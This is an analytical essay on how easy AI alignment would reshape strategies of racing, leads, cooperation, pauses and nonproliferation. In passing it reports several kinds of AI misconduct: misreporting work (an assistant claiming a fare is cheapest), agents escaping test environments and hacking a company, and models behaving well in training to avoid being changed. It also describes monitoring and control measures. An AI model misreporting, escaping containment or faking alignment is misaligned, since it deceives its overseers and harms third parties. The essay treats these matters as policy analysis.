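# How easy alignment changes the case for racing, pausing and national dominance in AI

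## What easy alignment means, and the choices it bears on

Whether a country should slow down AI development or try to win depends partly on whether advanced AI will reliably do what its operators want. Much of the public case for slowing down rests on the fear that people will lose control of AI by building systems that pursue their own aims and that nobody can stop. Without that fear, the case for slowing down has to rest on something else, and plans to build the most powerful systems first start to look safer.

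Both answers had prominent defenders in September 2026. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." It also quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who called racing forward at all costs absurd given the stakes. Pachocki worried that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Bessent's reason, that China won't pause, applies (if it applies at all) even to AI that obeys perfectly. We can find out how much of their disagreement would remain by supposing that the control problem is solved.

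### Alignment, superintelligence and superalignment

Alignment means getting an AI system to reliably pursue what its developers or operators intend. The operator is whoever directs the system, such as a company running a customer-service agent or an army staff planning supply routes. An aligned system can still make mistakes. If a manager asks an assistant for the cheapest flight and it overlooks an airline, it has failed at the task while still pursuing what the manager intended. If it books the first fare on the screen and reports it as the cheapest, because its training rewarded it for appearing to complete tasks, it has an alignment problem.

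Some researchers use "alignment" more broadly, for AI whose goals match human values or serve humanity at large. An AI aligned in this sense acts for the good by definition, so the definition alone settles most of the questions about racing and dominance. The narrower sense leaves open whom the AI serves, which is what a government has to worry about.

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary in how much they require. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), an announcement from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, defines it as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still described superintelligence as hypothetical in December 2026, though AI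 already performs some tasks at a level few people reach. Axios reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous questions in mathematics.

The phrase now also has an official American meaning. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had signed an order on September 29, 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", though Giella found that some agencies had still not switched. A spam filter that uses AI is super intelligence in this official sense, even though it is nowhere near superintelligence in the technical sense.

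Superalignment is the task of aligning AI systems much more capable than the people who supervise them. It has a separate name because ordinary training depends on human judgement. In one standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compared the problem to chess in its core views on AI safety (2023), where it said that a novice has great difficulty spotting a grandmaster's bad moves. A supervisor in the novice's position may reward advice that is persuasive but wrong, and training will then produce more of it. Anthropic proposed having AI systems do part of the supervising.

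### How easy is "easy"?

Easy alignment is the assumption that known methods, or modest extensions of them, keep even very capable AI reliably under its operators' direction. This includes superalignment, the alignment of systems whose work no person can fully check, so helpful, polite chatbots do not show that the assumption is true.

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* divided the spectrum of possible alignment difficulty into three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are largely sufficient. These are human feedback and "constitutional AI", in which an AI supplies much of the feedback by applying written principles. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, people cannot control a system that is broadly more capable than they are, so nobody should build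 one. Easy alignment covers the optimistic scenario and the easier end of the intermediate one. Anthropic called that end "medium-easy", and in it developers make good progress by iterating on techniques they already have.

None of this shows that alignment is easy. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Even if a good method existed, some developers might not apply it, or might skip steps because they were in a hurry.

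### Obedience and good outcomes

An AI system can cause great harm by doing exactly what its operator wants. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes how state security agencies in Xinjiang, in western China, have used facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to repress people on a scale that human officers alone could not have managed. The systems caused this harm while working as the agencies intended. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and wants tighter controls on the chips they can buy, so it has an interest in telling this story, but the surveillance is extensively documented.

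Reliability can make such harm worse. Repressive governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch, inform and arrest, and some of those people refuse. Barak (2026), a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, observes in the essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that AI agents sent after a government's political opponents would not leak, blow the whistle or resign.

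Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, and a model that refuses to help a poisoner is still aligned with its developer. These refusals protect the public as long as the developer means well and keeps control of the model. Anthropic points out that once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone with the skill can remove the safeguards. A thief who copies unpublished weights can also operate the model.

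Aligned AI could still cause harm even if everyone using it had decent intentions. If every firm in an industry used its AI lawfully and sensibly to cut costs, together they might put more people out of work in a year than the government could retrain in ten.

Easy alignment therefore leaves four dangers in place:

- Misuse: someone deliberately uses an obedient system to do serious harm, for instance to design a pathogen or break into a power grid.
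- War between states: a government that expects a rival's AI to make its weapons useless attacks while the weapons still work.
- Seizure of power: a small group in a government or a company uses AI in place of the soldiers, officials and staff whose cooperation it would otherwise need, and so escapes the limits on its rule.
- Change too fast to absorb: work, law and the balance between institutions shift more quickly than a society can adjust to, and ordinary politics stops coping.

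People inside the AI companies have warned of these dangers for years. Anthropic listed misuse, widespread automation and shifts in international power as the main risks remaining even in its optimistic scenario. In an essay reported by SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that once AI will not "go rogue", the next concern is misuse by humans, because a great many individuals would then carry a superintelligent genius in their pocket. He also describes political institutions as slow, comparing them to Treebeard, the walking tree in Tolkien's novels who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. AI models, by contrast, took four years to go from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

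The dangers can also combine. Barak sorts the ways AI could go badly into five families, including loss of control, and guesses that a bad outcome would most likely be a "hot mess", in which several failures, each survivable alone, together cause a disaster nobody chose. The model is the First World War, because none of the governments that entered it intended four years of global fighting. This is one person's guess about an unprecedented event, but it suggests that the four dangers are hard to consider separately, since a modest terrorist attack or a wave of job losses might matter mostly for the panic that follows. Whether delay would reduce any of these dangers is a separate question.

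### Five choices

Racing means building more capable AI as fast as possible to get there before rivals. American policy has leaned this way. An executive order of December 2025, quoted by the consultancy ML Strategies, committed the government to "sustain and enhance the United States' global AI dominance". According to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, the order treated heavy state regulation as an obstacle to beating adversaries in the AI race. "Dominance" can mean selling the AI that most of the world uses, or it can mean a decisive military advantage, enough to defeat any rival, including by disabling the rival's nuclear deterrent.

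Keeping a lead is a different policy from racing, though people often confuse the two. A lead is the time by which one developer, country or coalition is ahead of its nearest rival, and a country can widen it by slowing the rival as well as by moving faster itself. Anthropic favours keeping a lead. It estimates that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they enforced tighter limits on chip sales to China and stopped Chinese laboratories from training their models on the outputs of American ones. The current American lead is at least several months, on estimates that Anthropic calls uncertain. Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line where one side wins for good, whereas Anthropic expects a continuing contest.

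A lead appeals to cautious people because its holder can slow down without falling behind. A country 18 months ahead could use six months for testing and still be a year ahead, provided that its rival does not speed up. Two equally advanced countries have no such margin, and Anthropic expects companies in that position to feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures.

In cooperative development, rivals keep building more capable AI, either in a joint project or under common rules, with each able to check that the others comply. A proposal from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has elements of this. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group wants to delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, and Barak notes that the plan also calls for total research transparency and broad diffusion of AI. Cooperation can be partial, and it can be combined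 with the other choices. Anthropic, for example, supports both safety talks with Chinese experts and an American lead, and thinks the talks are most likely to succeed when the lead is large.

The frontier is the most capable AI systems at a given time, and a frontier pause is a halt or cap on building systems more capable than those. "Pausing AI" can cover far more. Barak lists six activities that someone might want to stop, including training bigger models, improving current ones, doing any AI research at all, and serving the models people already use. A frontier pause has to stop only the work that yields greater capability, so hospitals and programmers could keep using the systems they have.

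The effect of a pause on competition depends on who pauses. One developer can pause alone. OpenAI paused some of its frontier development in August 2026, Axios reported, after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's competitors remained free to continue. One state can pause every developer on its territory, which addresses competition at home but not abroad. Bessent's remark is an objection to that kind of pause.

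A pause by everyone requires an agreement between states and a way to detect cheating. As an objection to such a pause, Bessent's remark is only a prediction that China would refuse. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released on October 22, 2025, is most naturally read as a call for this kind of pause, since it names no country or company. It asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The prohibition would apply only to systems more capable than today's best, so developers could keep improving their systems for some time before reaching the limit.

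Nonproliferation means restricting who can obtain a dangerous capability while letting its most trusted holders keep developing it. The term comes from nuclear weapons policy, and Barak notes that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty entrenched the powers that had already tested a bomb. An AI company can do something similar by choosing its customers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds software vulnerabilities and chains them together on its own. One of those partners, the maker of the Firefox browser, then fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025.

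### Stopping the frontier and restricting a fixed capability level

A frontier pause targets abilities that no AI system has yet, while nonproliferation targets a fixed capability level, such as a given level of hacking skill, which becomes cheaper to reproduce after it first appears. Suppose, with invented numbers, that matching some hacking ability costs $100 million when the first laboratory reaches it, and that the cost then halves every year. After five years, it would cost about $3 million. A government that began by watching a handful of companies would then have to watch thousands of firms, universities and criminal groups. Reaching the new frontier would still be expensive, so only a few developers would be working there.

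A frontier pause prevents new abilities from appearing, but it does not remove the abilities of existing models, and the cost of copying those may keep falling as chips and methods improve. Restricting a fixed level slows the spread of a known ability, but it lets the strongest developers keep developing abilities that nobody has learned to defend against. It also leaves the restricted ability in few hands, which affects the risk of a seizure of power, and the restriction gets harder to enforce every year.

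Barak treats restrictions on what models will answer about biological and similar weapons as a way to gain time. Openly available models keep improving, so the restrictions will not block access to that knowledge forever. The extra time is useful if people use it to build defences that do not depend on models refusing requests, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting new viruses early and producing vaccines faster.

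## How the preferred strategy changes with alignment difficulty

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (2024), by Martin, Bullock and Katzke, a paper from the research group Convergence Analysis, is the fullest published comparison of these choices. It compares three strategies according to how hard alignment is and how soon very powerful AI arrives. If alignment is easy, the paper favors cooperation when there is plenty of time and a Western bid for supremacy when there is little. When there is almost no time, it favors a worldwide moratorium, even though the AI would do what its operators wanted.

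### Three strategies and two unknowns

Cooperative Development combines common rules for developers with a plan for defence. Companies and governments try to deploy protections, such as better cybersecurity and safeguards against engineered viruses, before dangerous abilities spread. Because those abilities are expected to spread eventually, the aim is to keep responsible developers as far ahead of irresponsible ones as possible. Some versions need only light regulation and private investment in defence, while in others a few favoured companies work closely with a government.

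Under Strategic Advantage, the United States, alone or with allies, nationalises its AI laboratories, formally or in effect, and tries to build advanced aligned AI first. It then uses its position to prevent others from having dangerous AI. The goal is a single dominant power, which goes well beyond keeping a lead of a year or two.

A Global Moratorium is a worldwide pause in frontier AI development, enforced by limiting the computing power used for training and sales of advanced chips. It need not be permanent. The plan *A Narrow Path*, for example, proposes 20 years.

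Timelines in the comparison refer to the time until transformative AI, meaning systems that can fully replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. Such systems could be less capable than superintelligence would be. "Short" means under five years, "medium" means five to 20, and "long" means more than 20.

The analysis uses the ten-level difficulty scale from *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, an earlier essay by Martin. At levels 1 to 3, developers can align transformative AI with current techniques, such as training on human feedback. At levels 4 to 7, they need methods that are still experimental, such as using AI to help supervise AI or inspecting a model's internal workings for signs of deception. At levels 8 to 10, they need a fundamentally new approach, or nothing works. Easy alignment covers the first three levels and arguably the fourth.

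Two more variables tend to move with these. One is takeoff speed, roughly how long AI takes to go from being unable to automate much of the economy to automating all of it. If transformative AI arrives late, takeoff is expected to be slow. The other is the balance between offence and defence, meaning how easy it is to cause destruction, compared with preventing it, once transformative AI is widely available. Easy alignment helps defenders because they can rely on their own AI systems. Short timelines help attackers because a defence often works only after a whole society has adopted it, whereas one attacker can use a new weapon as soon as it works.

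If alignment is easy and time is short, these two effects pull in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is stronger.

### What the authors prefer in each case

| | Extremely short (about three years) | Short (under 5 years) | Medium (5 to 20 years) | Long (over 20 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy alignment | Global Moratorium | Strategic Advantage | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |
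| Moderate difficulty | Global Moratorium | Strategic Advantage or Global Moratorium | Cooperative Development or Strategic Advantage | Cooperative Development |
| Very hard alignment | Global Moratorium | Global Moratorium | Global Moratorium | Cooperative Development |

If alignment is easy and transformative AI is more than 20 years away, cooperation has almost every advantage. Regulators have time to learn, and trustworthy AI is widely available for defence. Power also stays dispersed, so no single failure is fatal. Most of these advantages remain if transformative AI is five to 20 years away. A bid for supremacy that early would start an arms race and bring transformative AI closer without making victory more certain.

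If transformative AI is less than five years away, the paper favours Strategic Advantage instead. It predicts that pressure to race will make cooperation harder, and that dangerous abilities will reach malicious people before society has built its defences. A single government-controlled project could keep those abilities from spreading and change course quickly. Speeding up AI development is also less of a drawback when transformative AI is close anyway.

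The paper's example of an extremely short timeline was 2027, about three years after it appeared, and it makes more sense to read this as a three-year lead time than as a fixed date. In this case the paper turns to a moratorium, based on the expectation that transformative AI will invent at least some weapons that favour the attacker, and that a world with only a few years to prepare could not cope with them. The reason for stopping is therefore the risk of misuse, war and instability, which remains even if alignment is easy.

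The boundary between these last two cases is blurry. The paper gives misuse during very fast progress as the reason for both a dominant project at four years and a moratorium at three, but doesn't explain what changes in between. Presumably a project needs some minimum time to turn its lead into defences, but the paper doesn't estimate how much.

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* argues that if somebody is going to build transformative AI in any case, the risk that people misuse an aligned system does not depend on how hard it was to align. Suppose, with invented numbers, that misuse carries a 5 percent risk of catastrophe and that loss of control carries 20 percent when alignment is hard and 1 percent when it is easy. Adding the two gives a total risk of 25 percent in the hard case, a fifth of it from misuse, and 6 percent in the easy case, five sixths of it from misuse. Misuse therefore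 deserves a larger share of the attention when alignment is easy, but the overall case for stopping is weaker.

The table also shows that easier alignment can weaken the case for a national bid for supremacy, contrary to a common intuition. The case gets stronger as alignment goes from very hard to moderate, because winning is worthless if nobody can control the AI, but it can get weaker as alignment goes from moderate to easy. At moderate difficulty (levels 5 and 6), the authors think a national project may be worth having even on medium timelines, since ordinary regulation might not make companies careful enough. If alignment is easy, companies need less care, and this reason for centralising disappears.

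### What happens when the assumptions change

These preferences are the authors' judgements, not calculations from probabilities or payoffs. Their first aim is to avoid extinction and futures with more suffering than flourishing, and their second is to avoid getting stuck with bad or merely mediocre values. Someone who thought permanent authoritarian rule was as bad as extinction would probably prefer Strategic Advantage in fewer cases, since it puts so much power in one place.

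The paper also assumes that all three strategies are feasible, though not equally easy to bring about. It judges cooperation the closest to existing policy and a moratorium the furthest from it. A reader who thinks a worldwide moratorium will never happen has to remove it from the table. With easy alignment and extremely short timelines, that leaves Strategic Advantage, because the paper has already excluded cooperation there on the assumption that everyone would be too tempted to race or cheat. But a moratorium looks best when negotiators have the least time to arrange one. The paper suggests agreeing on one in advance, to take effect if, for instance, AI becomes able to replace human scientists entirely.

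Another assumption is that China is willing to deal in good faith. If it isn't, cooperation and a moratorium both become worse options, and the preference for Strategic Advantage extends into medium timelines. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 40 American and Chinese documents on AI policy and corporate governance and identified potential common ground for productive talks. This makes talks look worthwhile, but documents are weak evidence of how either government would behave if cheating promised a large advantage.

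The paper's case for Strategic Advantage depends on a different assumption, that bad actors will not invariably take over a military or industrial project to build aligned AI. This is a weak assumption, since it rules out only a certain takeover. If the chance of a takeover were one in three, say, a centralised project would still be a poor answer to misuse, and cooperation or a moratorium would look better on short timelines too. The same would be true if there were a high chance that a bid for supremacy would provoke a war.

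The table assumes someone who is roughly indifferent between the strategies before considering difficulty and timelines. The paper calls this assumption unrealistic but adopts it to isolate the effect of the two variables. The table therefore shows which way each variable should push someone, but not which strategy that person should choose overall. Suppose a reader scores cooperation 4 points above Strategic Advantage because of the danger of war, and shorter timelines add 3 points to Strategic Advantage. Cooperation still leads by 1 point, so the reader should still choose it.

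In comments outside the paper, Martin writes that an authoritarian bloc is a real threat and that democratic control of a dominant AI would be clearly better than control by a country like China. Martin still does not favour racing to beat China on current evidence, because an arms race would greatly raise the chance of nuclear war and of destructive misuse, and cooperation is still worth trying. Martin thinks some circumstances might leave no choice but to race, but that we are not yet in them. The table's listing of Strategic Advantage is therefore far from a recommendation to pursue it now.

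Finally, the table is based on the assumption that developers who can align their systems will do so. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a chart comparing the possible difficulty of alignment to historic feats, with the steam engine near the easy end. Evan Hubinger has said that if developers only have to train away behavioural problems that are easy to detect, alignment is about as hard as building the steam engine, and he expects them to succeed. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* disputes this, because a company that fears a competitor might skip even easy work. The essay also describes methods that work on one model and fail on the next, more capable one, but that would not count as easy alignment. If rushing is the main way easy alignment could go wrong, the objection applies most to Strategic Advantage, because that strategy creates the rush.

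### Which choices can be undone

According to the paper, a government does not have to choose one strategy for good, but some changes of strategy are much easier than others.

Cooperative Development leaves the most options open. A country can turn it into a moratorium by tightening the rules on frontier models, since the regulators and reporting requirements already exist. It can also abandon cooperation and make a bid for supremacy. This might happen without anyone deciding on it. If all the leading projects were in the United States and the government gradually took control of them, cooperation within the country would look much like Strategic Advantage to other countries.

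Switching back from Strategic Advantage to either of the other strategies is far harder. A government that has spent years trying to outpace and obstruct its rivals has given them reason to distrust any treaty it proposes, and arms races are hard to wind down. If alignment turned out to be harder than expected halfway through, the project would face intense pressure to cut corners.

A moratorium might give way to cooperation, and some of its advocates plan for that. The danger is a hardware overhang. If chips keep improving while frontier research stops, developers can use much more computing power when the ban ends, and AI may advance in a sudden jump. According to the paper, going from a moratorium to Strategic Advantage seems infeasible.

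Some critics doubt that a moratorium would ever end. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that a temporary ban would be extended by default, because nobody knows how to prove that a new system is safe when it might be hiding its intentions. This worry is weaker if alignment is easy and regulators can tell that it is, but it remains if nobody can demonstrate that. A ban meant to prevent misuse would need some other test for when to end.

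The paper suggests cooperation as the default for anyone unsure about alignment difficulty and timelines, where circumstances allow it. But cooperation lets capabilities spread among more developers, so a moratorium adopted later would require monitoring more of them than one adopted now.

### The dispute over a half-successful moratorium

When the paper appeared on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that cooperation is the better choice only if alignment is extremely likely to be easy. Even a modest chance that alignment is hard should favour a moratorium, the commenter argued, because misaligned AI would do far more harm than waiting, unless the moratorium had a reasonable chance of preventing good AI forever. In the commenter's view, choosing Strategic Advantage also requires confidence about timelines, about winning the arms race, and about being a better winner than the other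 side.

Martin conceded much of this. Each preference in the table depends on knowing how hard alignment is and how much time is left. With realistic uncertainty about both, a moratorium would probably do better than the table suggests. On Strategic Advantage, Martin replied that all three plans have enormous downsides, and that the central comparison is between one controlled project and many malicious people with transformative AI. Martin thinks American control would be preferable to Chinese control, but that this alone does not come close to justifying the strategy. Justifying it would also require that alignment be easy or moderately difficult, and that there be good evidence that an arms race is unavoidable.

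But Martin did not accept that a moratorium has little downside, because an attempt at one can fail. Martin thought a half-successful moratorium would be "the worst of all worlds" if alignment is feasible. Careful developers would obey it and lose their lead while less careful ones carried on, and when one of those built something dangerous, nobody would have the advanced AI needed to defend against it.

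A moratorium could partly succeed in several ways. In one that *We're Not Ready* describes, some countries pause and researchers move to others. In another, governments ban large training runs but leave people free to improve algorithms and build more chips. When such a ban ends, progress could be much faster than if there had been no pause, and the international race more intense. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that a pause is highly unlikely to get enough international backing, so supporters of a pause would either go ahead with too small a coalition or give up.

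Easy alignment weakens this argument, because Martin's example of a reckless rival building catastrophically misaligned AI is less likely if alignment is easy for the rival too. The rival could still build obedient AI and use it badly, or let others do so. The result could be terrible, but that depends on who the rival is and on whether the careful developers could have built effective defences in the time they gave up by pausing. A half-successful moratorium looks worst when alignment is feasible but burdensome enough that careless developers skip it.

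Other commenters argued about whether anyone could enforce a moratorium. One thought enforcement would take a totalitarian world government cracking down on personal computers, and that banning only large training runs would bring a minor delay at best. Another compared computing power to pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that governments restrict because people make methamphetamine from it. Someone replied that some pseudoephedrine always gets through, and with AI a single leak might be enough. How much leaks matter depends on the ban's purpose. Building superintelligence will probably require a huge project for years after it first becomes possible, so a leaky ban on frontier training could still delay it. But like any frontier pause, it would do little about the misuse of models that are already public.

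### Does difficulty settle the question?

If developers have a better than 95 percent chance of aligning advanced AI, and everyone knows it, they should carry on, because over a century of delay humanity would still face nuclear war, pandemics and other threats that advanced AI might help to prevent. If developers know that they will probably fail, they should stop. *Seth Herd's Shortform* similarly recommends shutting development down if alignment is very hard, and working hard on alignment if it is less difficult.

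The comparison shows broad agreement about the hard end. It describes development there as a "suicide race", in which it makes no difference who wins, and allows an exception only when there are decades left for research. Difficulty matters much less to the choice of strategy at the easy end, since all three strategies appear in the first row of the table, where only time varies. Martin suggests that the balance between offence and defence in whatever technologies come next may be the most important factor overall, and that it is extremely hard to predict.

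People who agree about how dangerous AI is can also disagree about what to do. A reply to Herd points out that someone might think catastrophe is likely and still expect government involvement to make things worse. Someone else might think the risk is fairly low but still want governments to end the race to reduce the risk further.

The most direct challenge came in the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, where one reader wrote that the difficulty of alignment implies little about whether slowing down is good. That depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk of failure and what harm it would do. Even with a 95 percent chance of success, a delay might be well worthwhile if two more years of work would raise the chance to 99 percent, but it would not improve the odds if they were the same at any speed.

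Another commenter answered that difficulty must matter at the extreme. If AI were certain to have good values by default, slowing down would presumably do net harm, though the tipping point is unclear. This is right, but it relies on the broad sense of alignment, in which the AI itself acts for the good. If AI were only certain to obey its operators, slowing down might do harm or good, because the delay might let a worse operator get powerful AI first, or it might give other people time to limit what the first operator can do.

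## Which pause proposals survive if alignment is tractable

People who want to stop or slow AI development have different reasons. If alignment turned out to be easy, some of their proposals would lose almost all their support, while others would lose one of several arguments.

### What the proposals rest on

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, call for a global ban on superintelligence in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect a superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone, including its makers. They think the ban can have no exceptions because a single project anywhere could do this. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, in the newsletter thezvi, quotes Soares's more recent view that people working with AIs on alignment are likely to settle on wrong answers. If alignment is easy,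 this case for a ban fails. Someone might still want a global ban to prevent war or misuse, but would have to argue for it separately and might accept a looser one.

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition that would be lifted only with both scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. If alignment is easy and scientists can show that it is, the consensus would be much easier to reach. Easy alignment would not by itself win public support, because voters might accept that superintelligence would obey its owners but still object to who those owners are.

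The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar distinction in an interview with Wiblin (2026). Ord wants a moratorium on superintelligence. He prefers that word to "pause" because a pause implies that development resumes automatically, whereas a moratorium stays until society finds a compelling case for ending it. He argues that humanity has established neither the safety nor the legitimacy needed to create superintelligence. Easy alignment would address much of the worry about safety, but better training methods cannot settle whether a few companies may legitimately make such a decision for everyone.

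Nobody voted on the printing press or the internet either, which has some force as an objection, but neither invention came with a risk that its first owner could overrule everyone else. A harder problem for Ord is that legitimacy has no obvious test. A referendum in one country would not bind the others, and requiring every country to agree would give each a veto.

American politicians tend to give more mixed reasons. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a ban on building more AI computing power in the United States. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a Washington Free Beacon opinion piece that opposes them, reports that they say the ban would stop a race to eliminate hundreds of millions of jobs or to build an AI that destroys the planet. The worry about jobs would remain even if AI were perfectly obedient, and might grow, because employers would trust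 obedient AI with more work.

The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill in the House, is less drastic. Its sponsors published an outline on November 19, 2026. In the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. She also cites threats to infrastructure and national security. The bill would give the government emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

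The emergency authority makes sense even if alignment is easy, because a model that attacks a hospital on a criminal's orders does as much damage as one that does so unprompted. The power to limit growth is harder to defend as a protection against misuse, because the government can block just the model that is dangerous in the wrong hands. Limiting the whole industry's pace needs another reason, such as giving defenders or workers time to adjust.

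### AI 2040 and its five plans

The most detailed proposal for going slower is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. In this scenario, called Plan A, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* also sketches four alternatives, which thezvi summarises in a line each.

| Plan | What happens | What changes if alignment is easy |
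|---|---|---|
| A: Coordinated slowdown | The United States and China jointly limit AI development and check on each other | Alignment research needs less time, but the dangers of an arms race and of concentrated power remain |
| B: Fight China | The United States sabotages other countries' projects to gain time | The extra time is worth less, and the sabotage is still provocative |
| C: Burn the lead | The leader uses up its lead to make its systems safer | A short delay is enough, so the leader keeps more of its lead |
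| D: Race | Developers build superintelligence as fast as they can | Loss of control becomes unlikely, but racing does nothing about the other dangers |
| S: Shut it all down | AI development stops | The main reason for stopping disappears |

Plan A responds to two dangers. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the plan, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that without it the world is heading for an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) that ends in either extinction or permanent rule by a technological oligarchy. Easy alignment deals with extinction by runaway AI, but it does nothing to prevent oligarchy, since an oligarch would want obedient AI.

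Under the plan, the two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move them into data centres that each side can inspect. In the early 2030s they let companies train stronger models under a shared ceiling, which rises for both countries at the same time. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI roughly as capable as the most brilliant people. They keep these systems in guarded data centres and put them to work on alignment, among other problems. Around 2040, once everyone is very sure that the AIs are aligned, the governments give them the final say over such things as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows.

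If alignment is easy, the stop in the mid-2030s could be much shorter, since its main purpose is alignment research. But people also use those years to decide what values the AIs should have and how far they should follow government orders or the general will of humanity, and the handover depends on what they decide. In Alexander's example, a leader attempts a coup and tries to launch nuclear missiles for no reason, and an AI refuses. A narrowly aligned AI with that leader as its operator would launch them. Plan A therefore needs rival governments to agree on when an AI should disobey them, and easy alignment does not provide that agreement.

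Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as basically an arms control deal, which lets both countries take time over safety without fearing that the other will cut corners. This reason for a deal would be weaker if cutting corners were harmless, but economic growth provides another. Alexander points out that if the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and the Chinese by 100 percent, the American economy would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years and could easily crush its rival. Forecasts of such fast growth are controversial. Plan A addresses this risk by confining AI-driven growth to zones that all parties monitor. A government that fears being left behind would want some such limit even if every AI did exactly what its operators asked.

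### Losing the feedback from capable models

The best-known argument that a pause would do harm comes from Nora Belrose's 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire*. Belrose argued that researchers get alignment right by trying a method on a capable model, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. A pause would confine them to models no more capable than GPT-4, the strongest public model at the time, and Belrose thought they could already align those pretty well. As evidence, Belrose pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose systems to study and worked mostly on theory. Belrose thought this work achieved very little and may have misled people.

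Belrose also gave a reason to expect trial and error to succeed. Developers can read and adjust every connection in a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain. In training, they calculate how a small change to each connection would affect the model's score, then adjust all the connections slightly to raise it. Belrose thought this would almost surely weaken any secret plan to harm people, since such a plan does not help a model score well and training tends to favour simple solutions.

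Training's weak point is that it corrects only what affects the score. A model that behaved well in training to avoid being changed would score as well as an honest one. Whether training produces such models is one of the main disagreements about alignment.

This part of the argument holds only if alignment is tractable but unfinished. If the first serious failure of a superintelligence would be fatal, as Yudkowsky thinks, trial and error stops working just when it matters most. And if known methods already work at every level of capability, little alignment research is left for a pause to slow down. Lost feedback therefore does the most harm when methods are good and improving but nobody knows whether they will work on the next generation, because a pause keeps people from finding out.

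The usual reply is that researchers can learn plenty from the models they have. That is much truer now than in 2023, because a pause today would leave them with systems that can do a good deal of the research themselves. Plan A would pause later, once AI can do the work of top scientists. Researchers would then monitor the systems' written reasoning, have other AIs watch for suspicious behaviour, and deliberately create misaligned models under tight control to see what they do. This would give researchers a lot of feedback, but only from models below the level that people are worried about, so the value of waiting probably falls as there is less left to learn from those models.

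### Hardware that piles up

Belrose next objected that a ban might leave behind a hardware overhang. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after 20 years. Existing models would improve even during the pause, since cheaper computing would let them spend longer on each problem.

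A pause can create an overhang however hard alignment is, but the harm the overhang does depends greatly on that difficulty. Belrose attributed almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to sudden jumps in capability, because they leave too little time to notice and fix mistakes. If alignment is easy, that risk is small with or without a jump. Someone confident about alignment still has reasons to dislike an overhang, because a sudden restart might put one developer far ahead of everyone else within months and would give the public less warning of what came next.

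The figures of 16 and 256 show how far the price of computing might fall, but a pause would also affect how much computing people buy. Ord suggests that a long moratorium might discourage speculative investment. Suppose that spending on AI chips fell to a quarter of its previous level because nobody could profit from bigger models. With computing 16 times cheaper, the industry would buy four times as much each year as before, rather than 16 times as much, so the overhang would be smaller but still serious.

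Governments could also restrict hardware. Only a few companies can design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. If necessary, Ord would extend the limits to the few companies that make crucial chipmaking equipment. In Plan A, both countries raise the computing limit in steps, so that developers use new computing power gradually. Each country also keeps the ability to destroy the other's computing power if the deal fails, which makes a sudden attempt to race ahead less attractive.

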